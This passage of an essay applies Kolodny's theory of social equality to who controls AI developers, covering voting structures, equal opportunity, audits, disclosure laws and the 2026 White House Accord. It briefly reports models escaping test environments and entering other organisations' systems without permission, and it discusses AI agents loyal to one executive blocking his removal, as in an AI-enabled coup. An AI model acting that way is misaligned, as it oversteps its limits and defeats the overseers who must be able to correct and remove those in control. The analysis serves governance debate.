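Mark Zuckerberg holds 61% of the votes at Meta, according to a shareholder proposal in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. A company filing reproduced by Boardroom Alpha implies that shares with ten votes each made up about 16% of the shares represented at Meta's 2026 annual meeting but about 66% of the votes. Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held about half the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company, also through ten-vote shares. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI,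 also concentrated power with Elon Musk when it went public, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026).

Anthropic's founders are more secure than a founder with ten-vote shares in one respect. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that their 50.1% of the vote is fixed, so new stock can't dilute it, and that a founder who gives away 98% of their own shares can keep a say in how to use it. But if no majority of the founders can agree, their votes follow the split among public shareholders. Four people who have to persuade one another guard against one person's whims better than a single founder does, though they aren't much better for someone who disagrees with all of them.

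### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a power on a set date or after a set event. The proposal at Meta was for one that would phase out the extra votes within seven years, or within another period that the board could justify. Its supporters say that 84% of outside shareholders backed equal votes in 2024, according to PRI. But Zuckerberg can defeat the idea as long as he holds the extra votes. Investors who want a sunset clause therefore need to insist on one before they invest.

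Anthropic has such a clause. The founders' special share lapses after 90 days in which fewer than three founders belong to their company. Founders can lose their places by resigning, dying, selling too many shares or giving the company cause to remove them. Most of these events are under the founders' control, so the clause could take decades to apply. According to Ya Libnan, the founders' successors also count towards the minimum, so it may take even longer. Having the share lapse on a fixed date would be a firmer limit.

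Who gets the power next also matters. When the founders' share lapses, the trust keeps its own, which has no expiry date. The board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* If the board still has seven members, no single year's election could replace a majority. Companies have used staggered boards to resist hostile takeovers, and Anthropic has long worried about AI falling into the wrong hands. The worry is reasonable, but the arrangement would slow well-meaning reformers as much as hostile buyers.

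Ending the special shares everywhere would not put the public in charge either, because votes would pass to whoever owns the most ordinary stock, usually large investment funds. The rental applicant in Nairobi would have new superiors, who might be less patient than the current ones.

### Lost expertise and small circles

People who oversee AI need time to learn the job. If this takes a year, beginners hold about a quarter of the seats at any time under staggered four-year terms, and all of them under one-year terms. Beginners depend on staff who stay. John Carey, Richard Niemi, Lynda Powell and Gary Moncrief surveyed state legislators across the US in 2002 and found that term limits had increased the power of governors and the bureaucracy over legislatures. In an AI developer, the executives and engineers who brief the board would probably gain power.

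This is an argument for terms of moderate length and for keeping former members as non-voting advisers. It is a weaker argument for having no term limits, because founders' knowledge remains available after they lose their votes.

The same survey found that term limits had almost no effect on the kinds of people who won seats. Something similar could happen in AI, where few people have the right experience and many of them know one another. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, where his knowledge should make him a better overseer than most. But if 30 people took turns in ten such posts, each would be out of power two-thirds of the time. Everyone else would always be under members of the same group, which would fit Kolodny's idea of a dominant group well.

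The membership of Anthropic's trust has changed more than the trust's rules might suggest. Only Shah remains of the five original trustees. Anthropic announced the departures of two of the others, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, when it announced the arrival of Tino Cuéllar, who has since left too. The trust now includes Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Neither built his reputation in AI, so trustees who choose their successors can evidently look beyond their own field, though they have no obligation to and nobody outside the trust can make them.

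### When removal depends on cooperation

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. It had the legal power to do so, but most of the staff revolted and investors applied heavy pressure. Four days later Altman was back, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving the board, as Stokel-Walker recounts. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about safety.

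Whether or not the board was right, the episode showed how much removing an executive depends on people who do not vote on it. Someone has to cancel the old executive's passwords, engineers have to take instructions from the new one, and banks and suppliers have to accept the new executive's signature. In 2023 the staff sided with the executive, but in another dispute they might side with the board, and an executive who refused to go would then be unable to run the company.

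Advanced AI could change this by doing the staff's work. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that people who seize power have always needed others to cooperate, and that AI systems loyal to one person could remove that need. The same reasoning applies to an executive at the end of a term. If AI agents managed the company's security, wrote its code and obeyed only him, a board vote to remove him might have no effect. Courts and police could still intervene, but they would face someone who controlled a very capable system.

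No developer has reached that point, since all still depend on large human staffs. But Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that building AI that improves AI is the core of its business plan, and the company says it will lose to rivals if it does not achieve this. Every job that moves from an engineer to a model removes someone who could have refused an order. A model can also refuse an order, but the person giving it may direct the model's training.

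Rotation will therefore have to be built into the systems as well as the company's charter. AI agents should take orders from whoever currently holds an office, and an executive's access should expire with the term unless the board renews it. The people who can restore that access should not report to the executive. A developer could test these arrangements by giving a deputy full control for a week each year, much as a careful company tests a backup by restoring files from it.

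## Equal opportunity to hold positions of control

If 30 experts take turns overseeing AI, everyone else may ask whether they could have been one of the 30. Many people think a hierarchy is acceptable as long as everyone had a fair chance of reaching the top. That chance matters less in Kolodny's theory.

### One vacancy and three candidates

Suppose a developer needs a new director to oversee tests of dangerous models. Ruth, Samuel and Tess apply and take an assessment that accurately measures the skills the job needs. Samuel is as talented and hard-working as Ruth, but his family was poor and he went to a much worse school. The last three columns of the table show each person's chance of getting the job under three meanings of equal opportunity, with a random draw to settle ties.

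| Candidate | Score now | Score if all had gone to equally good schools | Formal openness | Fair opportunity | Lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, rich family | 90 | 90 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Samuel, poor family | 80 | 90 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Tess, rich family | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

Formal openness means anyone may apply and the best-qualified applicant gets the job. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* also describes weaker forms, which forbid legal barriers but leave employers free to choose whom they like.

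John Rawls's stricter idea, fair opportunity, is that people with equal talent and equal willingness to use it should have the "same prospects of success regardless of their social class of origin". Samuel can complain that he did not have the same prospects. The remedy is better schooling years before anyone applies, because the developer can't give him skills he does not yet have by pretending that he scored 90.

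A lottery gives everyone the same chance, including Tess, who would probably do the job badly. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* points out that a lottery violates formal openness unless the candidates are equally qualified or finding out who is better qualified would cost too much.

### What opportunity does for Kolodny

A claim to improvement can be a claim to a chance at a job, but it concerns only how good Samuel's own prospects are, so it does not explain why they should be the same as Ruth's. In his own short summary of the book, Kolodny says that only an objection to inferiority can fully explain certain familiar ideas, including the claim to the same opportunity "that others in one's society enjoy." Valliere reports that Kolodny interprets Rawls's concern with equal opportunity in the same way.

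A simple case supports him. If the law bars women from becoming judges, a woman who would never have applied loses no prospects of her own, but she can still object that the law ranks her below men.

Equal opportunity does not necessarily make an inferior position acceptable. The only opportunity Kolodny treats as a tempering factor is the "sustained freedom to exit" involved in escapability. His extreme case, in *Is there an Objection to Workplace Hierarchy?*, is a slave contract that the slave can end at will, which hardly seems to be slavery. A chance to become the master is different because it is gone once somebody else wins the position.

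### A lottery for a slave master

Suppose 100 people hold a fair lottery, and the winner will own the other 99. Everyone has a 1% chance of winning. After the draw, the other 99 have to obey the winner for the rest of their lives.

By contrast, suppose a city appoints a judge by open competition, and a man with no aptitude for law has no chance of getting the post. If the judge settles his dispute with a neighbour impartially and according to law, he has no obvious complaint about being subordinate to her. He had a worse chance of becoming a judge than the slaves had of becoming the master, yet his position is far less objectionable than theirs.

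The two posts can each be open or closed, which gives four cases.

| | Everyone had a fair chance at the post | Some people had no chance because of their birth |
|---|---|---|
| Slave master | The slaves have a complaint about bondage | The slaves have a complaint about bondage, and those excluded by birth also have one about caste |
| Judge who follows the law | Nobody has either complaint | Those excluded have a complaint about caste, though not about being under this judge |

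Opening the post removes the complaint about caste in both rows, but whether it removes the complaint about bondage depends on what the post is. A fair draw explains why one person became the master instead of another, but not why anyone should own the 99. Voting is usually a better protection than a chance in a draw, yet Sharp writes that even if he and a million other bondsmen could vote for their next master, this would do little to temper his servitude.

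The losers are still slaves even if they agreed to the draw. Perhaps they can't accuse the winner of cheating them, but Kolodny does not think that people forfeit a complaint about inferiority by bringing that inferiority on themselves.

*The Egalitarian Quality of Lottocracy* (Jakobi, 2019) defends lotteries for political office, arguing that an equal chance of selection is as egalitarian as an equal vote, partly because it offers a chance of real influence while a single vote has hardly any impact. This is a good argument about how to distribute political power. But the lotteries people seriously propose are for seats in large assemblies with short terms, where each member has one vote among hundreds, and those limits are most of what makes them egalitarian. If a lottery gave one person the whole assembly's power for life, everyone would still have had an equal chance of selection, but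 few people would call the result egalitarian.

Opportunity can also affect how people regard one another. Winning a competition, unlike winning a draw, may give someone reason to feel superior to the losers. Valliere describes how esteem for a particular achievement can "bleed outward" until it affects how people see the whole person. An engineer who trains an excellent model deserves esteem for that. But if legislators then defer to the engineer about schools or war, fair competition for technical jobs has helped create a disparity that it can't justify.

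### How people come to control AI

Most positions of control over AI are not filled by open competition. Some people get them by founding a company, which almost anyone may legally do, but it takes money and skilled staff. DeepMind had three founders, OpenAI eleven, Anthropic seven and xAI twelve. Women held three of these 33 places, and Elon Musk held two. All seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, so a job at one frontier developer can prepare people to start another.

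Capital is the second route to a position of control. Anyone with the money can buy shares in a listed developer, but at several companies the founders have kept the votes that decide who runs the company. New founders depend on investors. According to the older encyclopedia entry, formal openness requires lenders to judge applicants by the profit they expect rather than by who the applicants are. Companies founded only by women have received roughly 2% of American venture capital in recent years, according to the data firm PitchBook. This figure alone doesn't prove bias, since it doesn't show how many women applied or what they proposed.

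Boards usually fill their own vacancies. Anthropic's trustees, for example, elect their successors. Trustees who privately approach an eminent economist may find the best person for the post, and some views of merit would allow this, according to the current encyclopedia entry. Other views value open competition because it gives applicants a chance, which a private approach denies to everyone else.

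Technical jobs are more open, because developers advertise many of them. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among those it ranked in the top 20%, 47% had earned their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, but 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. American employers evidently hire many people from other countries. But Interface, a think tank in Berlin, found in 2024 that women made up only 22% of AI professionals worldwide and less than 14% of the field's senior executives.

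Class matters too, though developers do not publish their leaders' family incomes. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg each attended one of twelve highly selective private American universities, which fewer than 1 in 200 Americans attend. Altman and Zuckerberg left without a degree, so a diploma was not essential. Raj Chetty, David Deming and John Friedman found in 2023 that children from the richest 1% of American families were more than twice as likely to attend one of these universities as middle-class children with the same test scores. This gap comes close to directly violating Rawls's condition, since test scores roughly measure developed talent.

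Governments fill their posts differently. The US president must be a citizen from birth, which excludes naturalized citizens such as Musk, who was born in South Africa. In China, the most powerful officials come from the Communist Party, which has about 100 million members. The 24-member Politburo that took office in 2022 had no women. The older encyclopedia entry gives two hypothetical examples: a party that admits people strictly by examination, and an autocrat who wins the post by submitting the best application. Both would satisfy formal openness, although everyone else would still have to obey them.

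### People outside the United States and China

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they could identify was in the United States, and about 15% was in China. Their data covered only part of the world's capacity, so the true shares could differ. That same year, researchers at the University of Oxford counted data centres built for AI in only 32 countries, which left more than 150 countries with none.

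A country can host a data centre without controlling what runs there. The Oxford team found that American and Chinese companies ran more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations could use for AI. If one of these companies built a data centre outside Nairobi, Kenya might gain jobs and some power to regulate it, but mostly the same people would decide what ran there.

A talented Kenyan engineer can try to join the controllers by emigrating. This usually takes an expensive degree, a job offer and a visa, and the United States has for years used a lottery to choose among applicants for its main skilled-worker visa. Demis Hassabis, who is British, instead helped found DeepMind in London. But Google bought the company in 2014, so his success did not give Britain a British-owned frontier developer.

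It is unclear whether the rental applicant in Nairobi has any claim to equal opportunity. According to the older encyclopedia entry, people usually apply the idea within one country at a time, and few object when Austrian universities turn away Chinese students. Kolodny's reference to others "in one's society" sets a similar limit. But an Austrian university does not decide how landlords assess people in China. If a developer's continuing power over the applicant is enough to put her beneath the people who control it, it seems arbitrary to ignore her when asking who may become one of them.

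### Competence and prejudice

Selecting on competence is easy to defend where mistakes could kill people. A director who can't understand a test result may approve a model that helps someone make a virus, and everyone at risk has a claim to better protection. Kolodny's impersonal justification also supports selecting on competence, just as it counts against hiring a nephew.

Deciding how much competence a post needs is harder. Suppose the developer sets a pass mark of 75 and draws lots between Ruth and Samuel. Samuel gets the even chance he would have had with better schooling, but the expected score of the new director falls from 90 to 85. On a board of seven this may be a small loss, especially if Samuel understands problems that the others have never faced. It would be a serious loss if the director alone had to decide, within an hour, whether to shut down a dangerous system.

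Qualifications can also reflect other people's prejudices. The current encyclopedia entry discusses a restaurant owner who has no racial prejudice but whose customers do, so hiring a minority waiter would lose the restaurant business. If pleasing customers is part of the job, the minority applicant is less "qualified". Similarly, a developer may want a chief executive who can raise billions of dollars. If investors trust men who remind them of earlier founders, a board that selects for fundraising will favour those men even if its members have no such preference.

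Competence does not show that someone should be in charge, either. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund warned against the "expert/boss fallacy", the assumption that people who know better are therefore entitled to rule. He still takes rule by the wise, which he calls "epistocracy", seriously as a challenge to democracy. A virologist may be the best person to judge how dangerous a model is, but other people can reasonably want a say in how much danger to accept in return for new medicines, because that depends partly on what they value.

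### New people in the same posts

If developers filled positions of control so fairly that sex, class and nationality made no difference, they would remove a serious wrong and weaken a habit of deference. At present, people who see the same sort of person in charge year after year may start to defer to anyone of that sort. Kolodny calls a quality that prompts such deference a "basing trait". A trait can have this effect even if nobody believes that it makes a person better.

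Decisions might also improve. A director who had worked in Nairobi's informal economy would know that a gap in someone's employment record often means only that their work wasn't recorded. But Kenya has about 0.7% of the world's people, so a board of seven that reflected the world's population would have only about a one in twenty chance of including a Kenyan.

*What Could Justify Representative Democracy* (2018) gives equal access to political office a similarly limited role. It argues that the distinctive features of representative democracy are in themselves a problem for equality, and treats equal access as a reason to prefer some versions over others. Likewise, open recruitment makes some sets of posts with power over AI better than others, but it doesn't reduce the power those posts carry.

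In *Equality of Opportunity*, the philosopher Charles Frankel quotes the economic historian R. H. Tawney, who imagined tadpoles consoling themselves that, although most of them would die as tadpoles, a lucky few would become frogs and lecture the others on how to succeed. An engineer who rises from a poor district of Nairobi to a developer's board may do much more for the people she left behind than lecture them. But if she votes to mark applicants down for gaps in their employment, the rental applicant has no more power to stop her than to stop a director from California.

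## Answerability to the people affected

If the rental applicant in Nairobi can't stop a director from marking her down, she might at least make the director answer for it. Two of Kolodny's secondary factors apply here. Downward accountability means that people with power have to answer to those subject to it, and upward unaccountability means that those subject to power don't have to answer to the people who hold it.

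### What answering for a decision involves

Many scholars now use a definition of accountability that the political scientist Mark Bovens gave in 2007. Under it, people are accountable to a forum, such as a court or a parliament, if they have to explain and justify their conduct to the forum, the forum can question them and pass judgement, and they may face consequences.

Each part can exist without the others. The letting agent might tell the applicant that the model scored her 41 out of 100 because of an eight-month gap in her employment, and then ignore her reply. An ombudsman might decide that the gap was irrelevant but have no power to change anything. A regulator might fine the agent for careless screening without anyone telling the applicant why she lost the flat.

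Kolodny seems to want more than an explanation and a penalty. In Valliere's account, downward accountability depends on three kinds of control over officials: directing them, choosing them and reviewing their decisions. Kolodny calls the power of review regulative control, the ability to constrain or overrule a decision soon after an official makes it. Speed matters to the applicant because a ruling in her favour helps little once somebody else has moved in.

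Valliere doubts that review removes anyone's inferiority, because a promise to deal with abuses later does not change who is in charge today. But an official who expects a review has a reason today to keep to the purposes of the office, so accountability can support least discretion before anyone complains. Accountability also doesn't require abolishing the hierarchy. In *On Accountability and Hierarchy*, Bendor and Swistak (2024) use a formal proof to dispute the view, held by many scholars, that the two conflict.

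People also disagree about whom the powerful should answer to. Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane distinguished two models in 2005. In one, people with power answer to those who entrusted them with it, and in the other they answer to those it affects. A chief executive can answer fully to the shareholders who elected the board without answering to the applicant at all. Kolodny's factor requires people with power to answer to those it affects.

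### A judge and a boss

A judge who sentences a man for burglary has to give her reasons in open court, and he can appeal to a higher court that may reduce the sentence. She therefore answers to him for her decision, though he can't decide the appeal himself. If he could, she would have to please the people she sentences, and burglary victims would have reason to complain.

Upward unaccountability makes more sense as a protection for what people do about the power itself, such as appealing, complaining or voting against an official. It can't plausibly mean that people under a power never have to answer for anything, since the man also has to answer to the court for the burglary. A right of appeal would be dangerous to use without a rule like the one the US Supreme Court laid down in 1969, which bars judges from imposing a heavier sentence after a retrial to punish someone for a successful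 appeal.

Suppose the boss of a call centre records every call and reads the staff's private messages. He may have a good reason to listen to calls, since customers deserve correct answers. But by reading the messages, he also learns who has complained about him to the owners. Even if he explained his decisions at monthly meetings and let staff appeal to a panel, he would still violate upward unaccountability. He might eventually hear few complaints at the meetings, because staff would know he could read their messages.

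Valliere has a more general doubt about both factors. One politician or capitalist can perhaps be held accountable, but it is unclear how a whole class could be. If the people who run developers, regulators and auditing firms all come from the same small circle, they may answer to one another but not to anyone outside it.

### The forums that exist now

AI controllers already answer to several groups, though few of those groups act for the people affected.

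| Forum | What it learns | What it can do | For whom it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Accounts, and risks that could affect the share price | Sell, sue, or vote where founders don't outvote them | Themselves |
| Trustees and nonprofit boards | Internal reports and notice of major decisions | Replace directors | A mission, as they interpret it |
| Courts | Evidence that the parties can compel | Award damages and issue orders | Whoever has a valid legal claim |
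| Regulators | Safety plans and incident reports | Impose or seek fines and, in the EU, order a model off the market | The public of one state or of the EU |
| Auditors | Whatever their access covers | Report what they find | Usually the company that hired them |
| Users | Published reports and their own experience | Complain or leave | Themselves |

Users have had some success in getting OpenAI to reverse its decisions. In April 2025, after complaints, the company withdrew an update that made ChatGPT flatter people, and published an account of what had gone wrong. That August it removed an older model, GPT-4o, then restored it for paying customers within days because so many users objected. But it retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. Users had put pressure on OpenAI for a time, without any power to review its decision.

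Courts can learn far more, because a claimant can demand internal documents. A mother in Florida sued Character.AI and Google after her son's death, and in May 2025 a judge let most of her claims proceed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026. A settlement may be the best result for a grieving family, but it means no court decides in public what the companies should have done.

The applicant has more recourse against her agent than against the developer. Under Kenya's Data Protection Act, an agent who lets software alone make a significant decision about her must tell her, and she can ask for a new decision that doesn't rest solely on the software. This protection is weaker if a person glances at the software's score before rejecting her, and it doesn't require the people who trained the model to explain anything.

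### What the disclosure laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. All covered developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

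The law therefore gives the public an explanation but leaves the judging to state officials. Anyone may report an incident to the office, but these reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaking the disclosure rules. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company with the heavier duties. The law also protects some employees who report dangers. This protection may matter more than the fine, because these employees know what a company has left out of its disclosures.

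New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. It allows only 72 hours to report an incident, creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations.

The EU's AI Act has much stronger sanctions. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documents for regulators, give information about their models to companies that build on them, and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses a systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the provider must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a model off the European market. *AI Act Documents* warned of gaps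 in whistleblower protection and recommended a dedicated whistleblower channel, which the EU's AI Office opened in November 2025.

These laws do little to address ordinary unfairness by a frontier model. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model that caused a million applicants to each lose out on a flat would not meet this definition. The EU Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions, for instance in hiring, but the explanation comes from the organisation that used the system, such as the employer.

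### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers companies should have: internal controls on their models, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

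The Accord followed several incidents in which models got out of test environments, including four in which Anthropic's models entered other organisations' systems without permission. The Accord created no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the six companies agreed to in December. By 31 December each should have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum standards for those controls, and should aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. The companies agreed to no date for finishing an audit, and none of the five commitments requires them to publish the auditor's findings.

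Under this arrangement the auditor answers to the board, which answers to whoever can replace it. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg can replace the board. He signed the Accord for the company, and the audit might concern his conduct. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they will help write the rules they are judged by.

An audit could still have legal effects. Delaware law, which governs several of these companies, lets shareholders sue directors who ignore clear warnings or make no effort to monitor a central risk. In 2019 the state's supreme court allowed such a suit against directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell after contaminated products killed three people. A damning audit would make it harder for an AI developer's directors to plead ignorance. But the company normally receives the damages in such suits, not the people harmed.

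The quality of the audits depends partly on who conducts them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells AI assurance and would benefit from strict requirements, but the history of financial auditing supports her worry. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work for the company, whose accounts turned out to be badly misleading. A new auditing body, AVERI, has proposed four levels of assurance for frontier AI, so that readers can tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. Under AVERI's framework, an audit is credible only if the auditors have deep access, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

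The government's own reviews are no easier for outsiders to check. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) explains that a June executive order gave the government access to a covered model up to 30 days before other trusted partners. In September a coalition asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing models, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that such a review itself needs public oversight. This seems right, because nobody can tell whether officials applied their criteria fairly without knowing the criteria.

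### The bill Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a court could block a model for 45 days. The Commerce Department would first have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk on the scale that California defines as catastrophic, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). No other agency could suspend a model.

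Evaluators would register with the department and tell it of any imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay them, provided the fee did not depend on the result. Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could certify themselves. Hashim contrasts this with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress, which has standards and licences. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The draft would also override state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and would not let the department set standards for evaluators later.

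The provision on courts is harder to assess. In June the government had made Anthropic restrict two models and, according to the company, had not given detailed written support for its position. Having to persuade a judge would make officials explain themselves, which protects customers as well as Anthropic. But under the draft, judges would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public, and not, as Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out, the harm of leaving the model available. A fair hearing would consider both. Only the department could bring a case, so people at risk from a model would have to persuade officials to act for them.

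Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put the company's existing proposals into legislative language and did not include everything the company wanted. He called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answers that people who circulate a bill show what they would accept. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that Dario Amodei said in December that he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task.

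For a few days the company had to answer to outsiders because someone had leaked the draft. It explained itself, experts judged the draft, and the company agreed to change part of it. But nobody can rely on a leak happening the next time.

### Asking the public

Developers have also asked members of the public how models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a model and vote on one another's suggestions. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. The company trained a small test model on the public's version and found it as capable as a comparison model and less biased across nine social categories.

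The exercise had a modest effect on Anthropic's products. In March 2024 the company said it had added one principle from the exercise, about respect for people with disabilities, to the list it used to train Claude. It has since replaced that list with a new constitution, and it had no obligation to consult the participants again.

OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to experiment with democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to judge possible answers to contentious questions, and compared their views with its Model Spec. The participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI drafted changes, adopted some, and said which it was not adopting.

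OpenAI said which proposals it had turned down, so participants learned more about what had happened to their views than they would have from most surveys. But OpenAI chose the questions and made the final decision, and it faced no penalty beyond bad publicity if it ignored the participants. These exercises resemble a landlord's survey of tenants, which may well lead to better heating but doesn't oblige the landlord to act on the answers. If developers promised in advance to explain every rejection to the same participants, and to reconsider if most of them were dissatisfied, the participants would have a limited power of review.

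### Developers who watch their users

People who use AI answer to its developers much more than developers answer to them. Automated systems scan users' conversations for signs of misuse, and staff may read flagged ones, but users can't read the executives' conversations. The company can also close a user's account or contact the police.

There is a strong safety case for monitoring how people use AI models. Monitoring allowed Anthropic to detect a hacking campaign in September 2025 that had used Claude against about 30 organisations. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, closed the accounts and warned the targets.

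A case in Canada shows how much depends on an AI company's judgement. In June 2025, OpenAI banned a user over conversations about violence. Its staff considered telling the police but decided that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent plan. In February 2026, the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI arguably should have reported more, but a lower threshold would also send police to the homes of novelists and people with angry fantasies. Whatever the right threshold is, a private company set the one that was used, and the people of Tumbler Ridge had no way to question it beforehand.

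A developer can check users' conversations for attacks without violating upward unaccountability, much as a court can try a man for burglary, but using the same access to find critics would violate it. A reporter who uses a developer's model to draft an article about that developer has to trust the company not to look. Developers could reduce the need for this trust by recording every time an employee opens a conversation, limiting the permitted reasons for doing so, and letting an outside body inspect the records. They should also tell banned users why they were banned, unless this would help an attacker, and let someone outside the enforcement team hear appeals.

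Developers can also use the courts to demand answers from critics. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Calvin, who had campaigned for SB 53, for his private messages about the bill. The company said it wanted to know whether Elon Musk, with whom it was in a legal dispute, was behind Encode's opposition to its restructuring. Litigants are entitled to ask for relevant evidence, and a judge can narrow the request. But a small organisation might hesitate to criticise a company that can impose these legal costs on it.

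### Lazar's duties of explanation

Lazar argues that people who govern with algorithms owe explanations to the whole political community, not only to the person an algorithm has evaluated. He holds that power must be used in a legitimate way, and by people with the authority to use it. His publicity requirement adds that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine whether both conditions are met. They can do this only if the powerful can explain their decisions, including the role computational systems play in them.

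The applicant's case shows why explaining a decision to one person is not enough. She may accept that a gap in her employment counted against her without knowing that the model ignores similar gaps in wealthier districts. Discovering this requires comparing many applications, so a journalist or a tenants' group needs information about the whole pattern of decisions.

The people in charge of a large model can explain what they trained it to do, how they tested it and why they thought it good enough to assess tenants, even though nobody fully understands why it gives a particular answer. If they can't explain these things, Lazar's argument implies that they should not use it to exercise that kind of power. Courts can work with a judge's stated reasons without fully understanding her brain, because other people can test those reasons against the law and her earlier decisions. A model's account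 of its own reasoning is less reliable evidence, since it may not describe what produced the answer.

Another objection is that explanations help people cheat. If a developer published exactly how its classifiers recognise requests about weapons, some people would learn to get past them. This justifies giving the details to an inspector in confidence, while telling the public what the classifiers are for and how often they make mistakes.

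Lazar's duty covers the first part of accountability better than the other two. A developer could explain a bad rule perfectly and still keep it. The explanation would still have some value, because giving people reasons treats them as capable of judging for themselves, which is a form of consideration. But the applicant is not a member of the political community that governs the Californian company, so an explanation owed only to that community would reach her only if someone there happened to publish it.

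### An auditor nobody affected chose

An expert audit can help people who have never heard of it, just as engine inspections make airline passengers safer. An auditor who catches executives using a model for private ends makes least discretion more likely, which tempers the executives' power over everyone.

If a company's board hires the auditor, keeps the report and decides what to do about it, the executives answer to the board rather than to the people affected, and everyone else has to hope that the board cares. Answering to a regulator's auditor is better when the findings are public and someone outside the company can act on them. But an auditor who can stop a release also has power over everyone who wants the model, and has to answer for using that power.

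People without technical knowledge can still have an expert who works for them. In Britain, recognised trade unions have been able to appoint workplace safety representatives since the 1970s. The representatives can inspect the premises, investigate accidents and take complaints to the employer, and the union can remove them. Most of their colleagues could not judge a ventilation system, but they can tell whether their representative listens and reports back.

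Patients' groups and tenants' associations could have a similar right to appoint an auditor, who would keep trade secrets confidential but publish conclusions. An auditor for tenants in Nairobi could ask how a model treats gaps in employment, test it on old rental applications and take the results to Kenya's data protection commissioner. But the developer would have little reason to give the auditor access unless Kenya made it a condition of supplying the model to letting agents there.

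## Equal influence over those who decide

Equal influence would give everyone subject to a developer's power the same opportunity to influence its future decisions. An auditor can hold the developer accountable for past decisions without giving anyone else this opportunity. Valliere considers equal influence the most important of Kolodny's secondary factors because Kolodny's case for democracy depends on it.

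### What counts as equal influence

Kolodny sets six conditions, as Valliere lists them. Suppose a town of 10,000 adults votes on whether to close its library.

People need influence, which is different from getting their way. A woman who votes to keep the library and loses has as much influence as anyone on the winning side. If her town had a mayor for life who happened to share all her tastes, she would always get what she wanted but have no influence.

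Her influence has to equal other people's, but it can be tiny. One vote in 10,000 will almost never decide the outcome. Taken alone, this condition would let the town decide by tossing a coin, since everyone would then equally have no influence. Kolodny accepts that nobody would be anyone's inferior then, but he holds that democracy also requires some positive influence.

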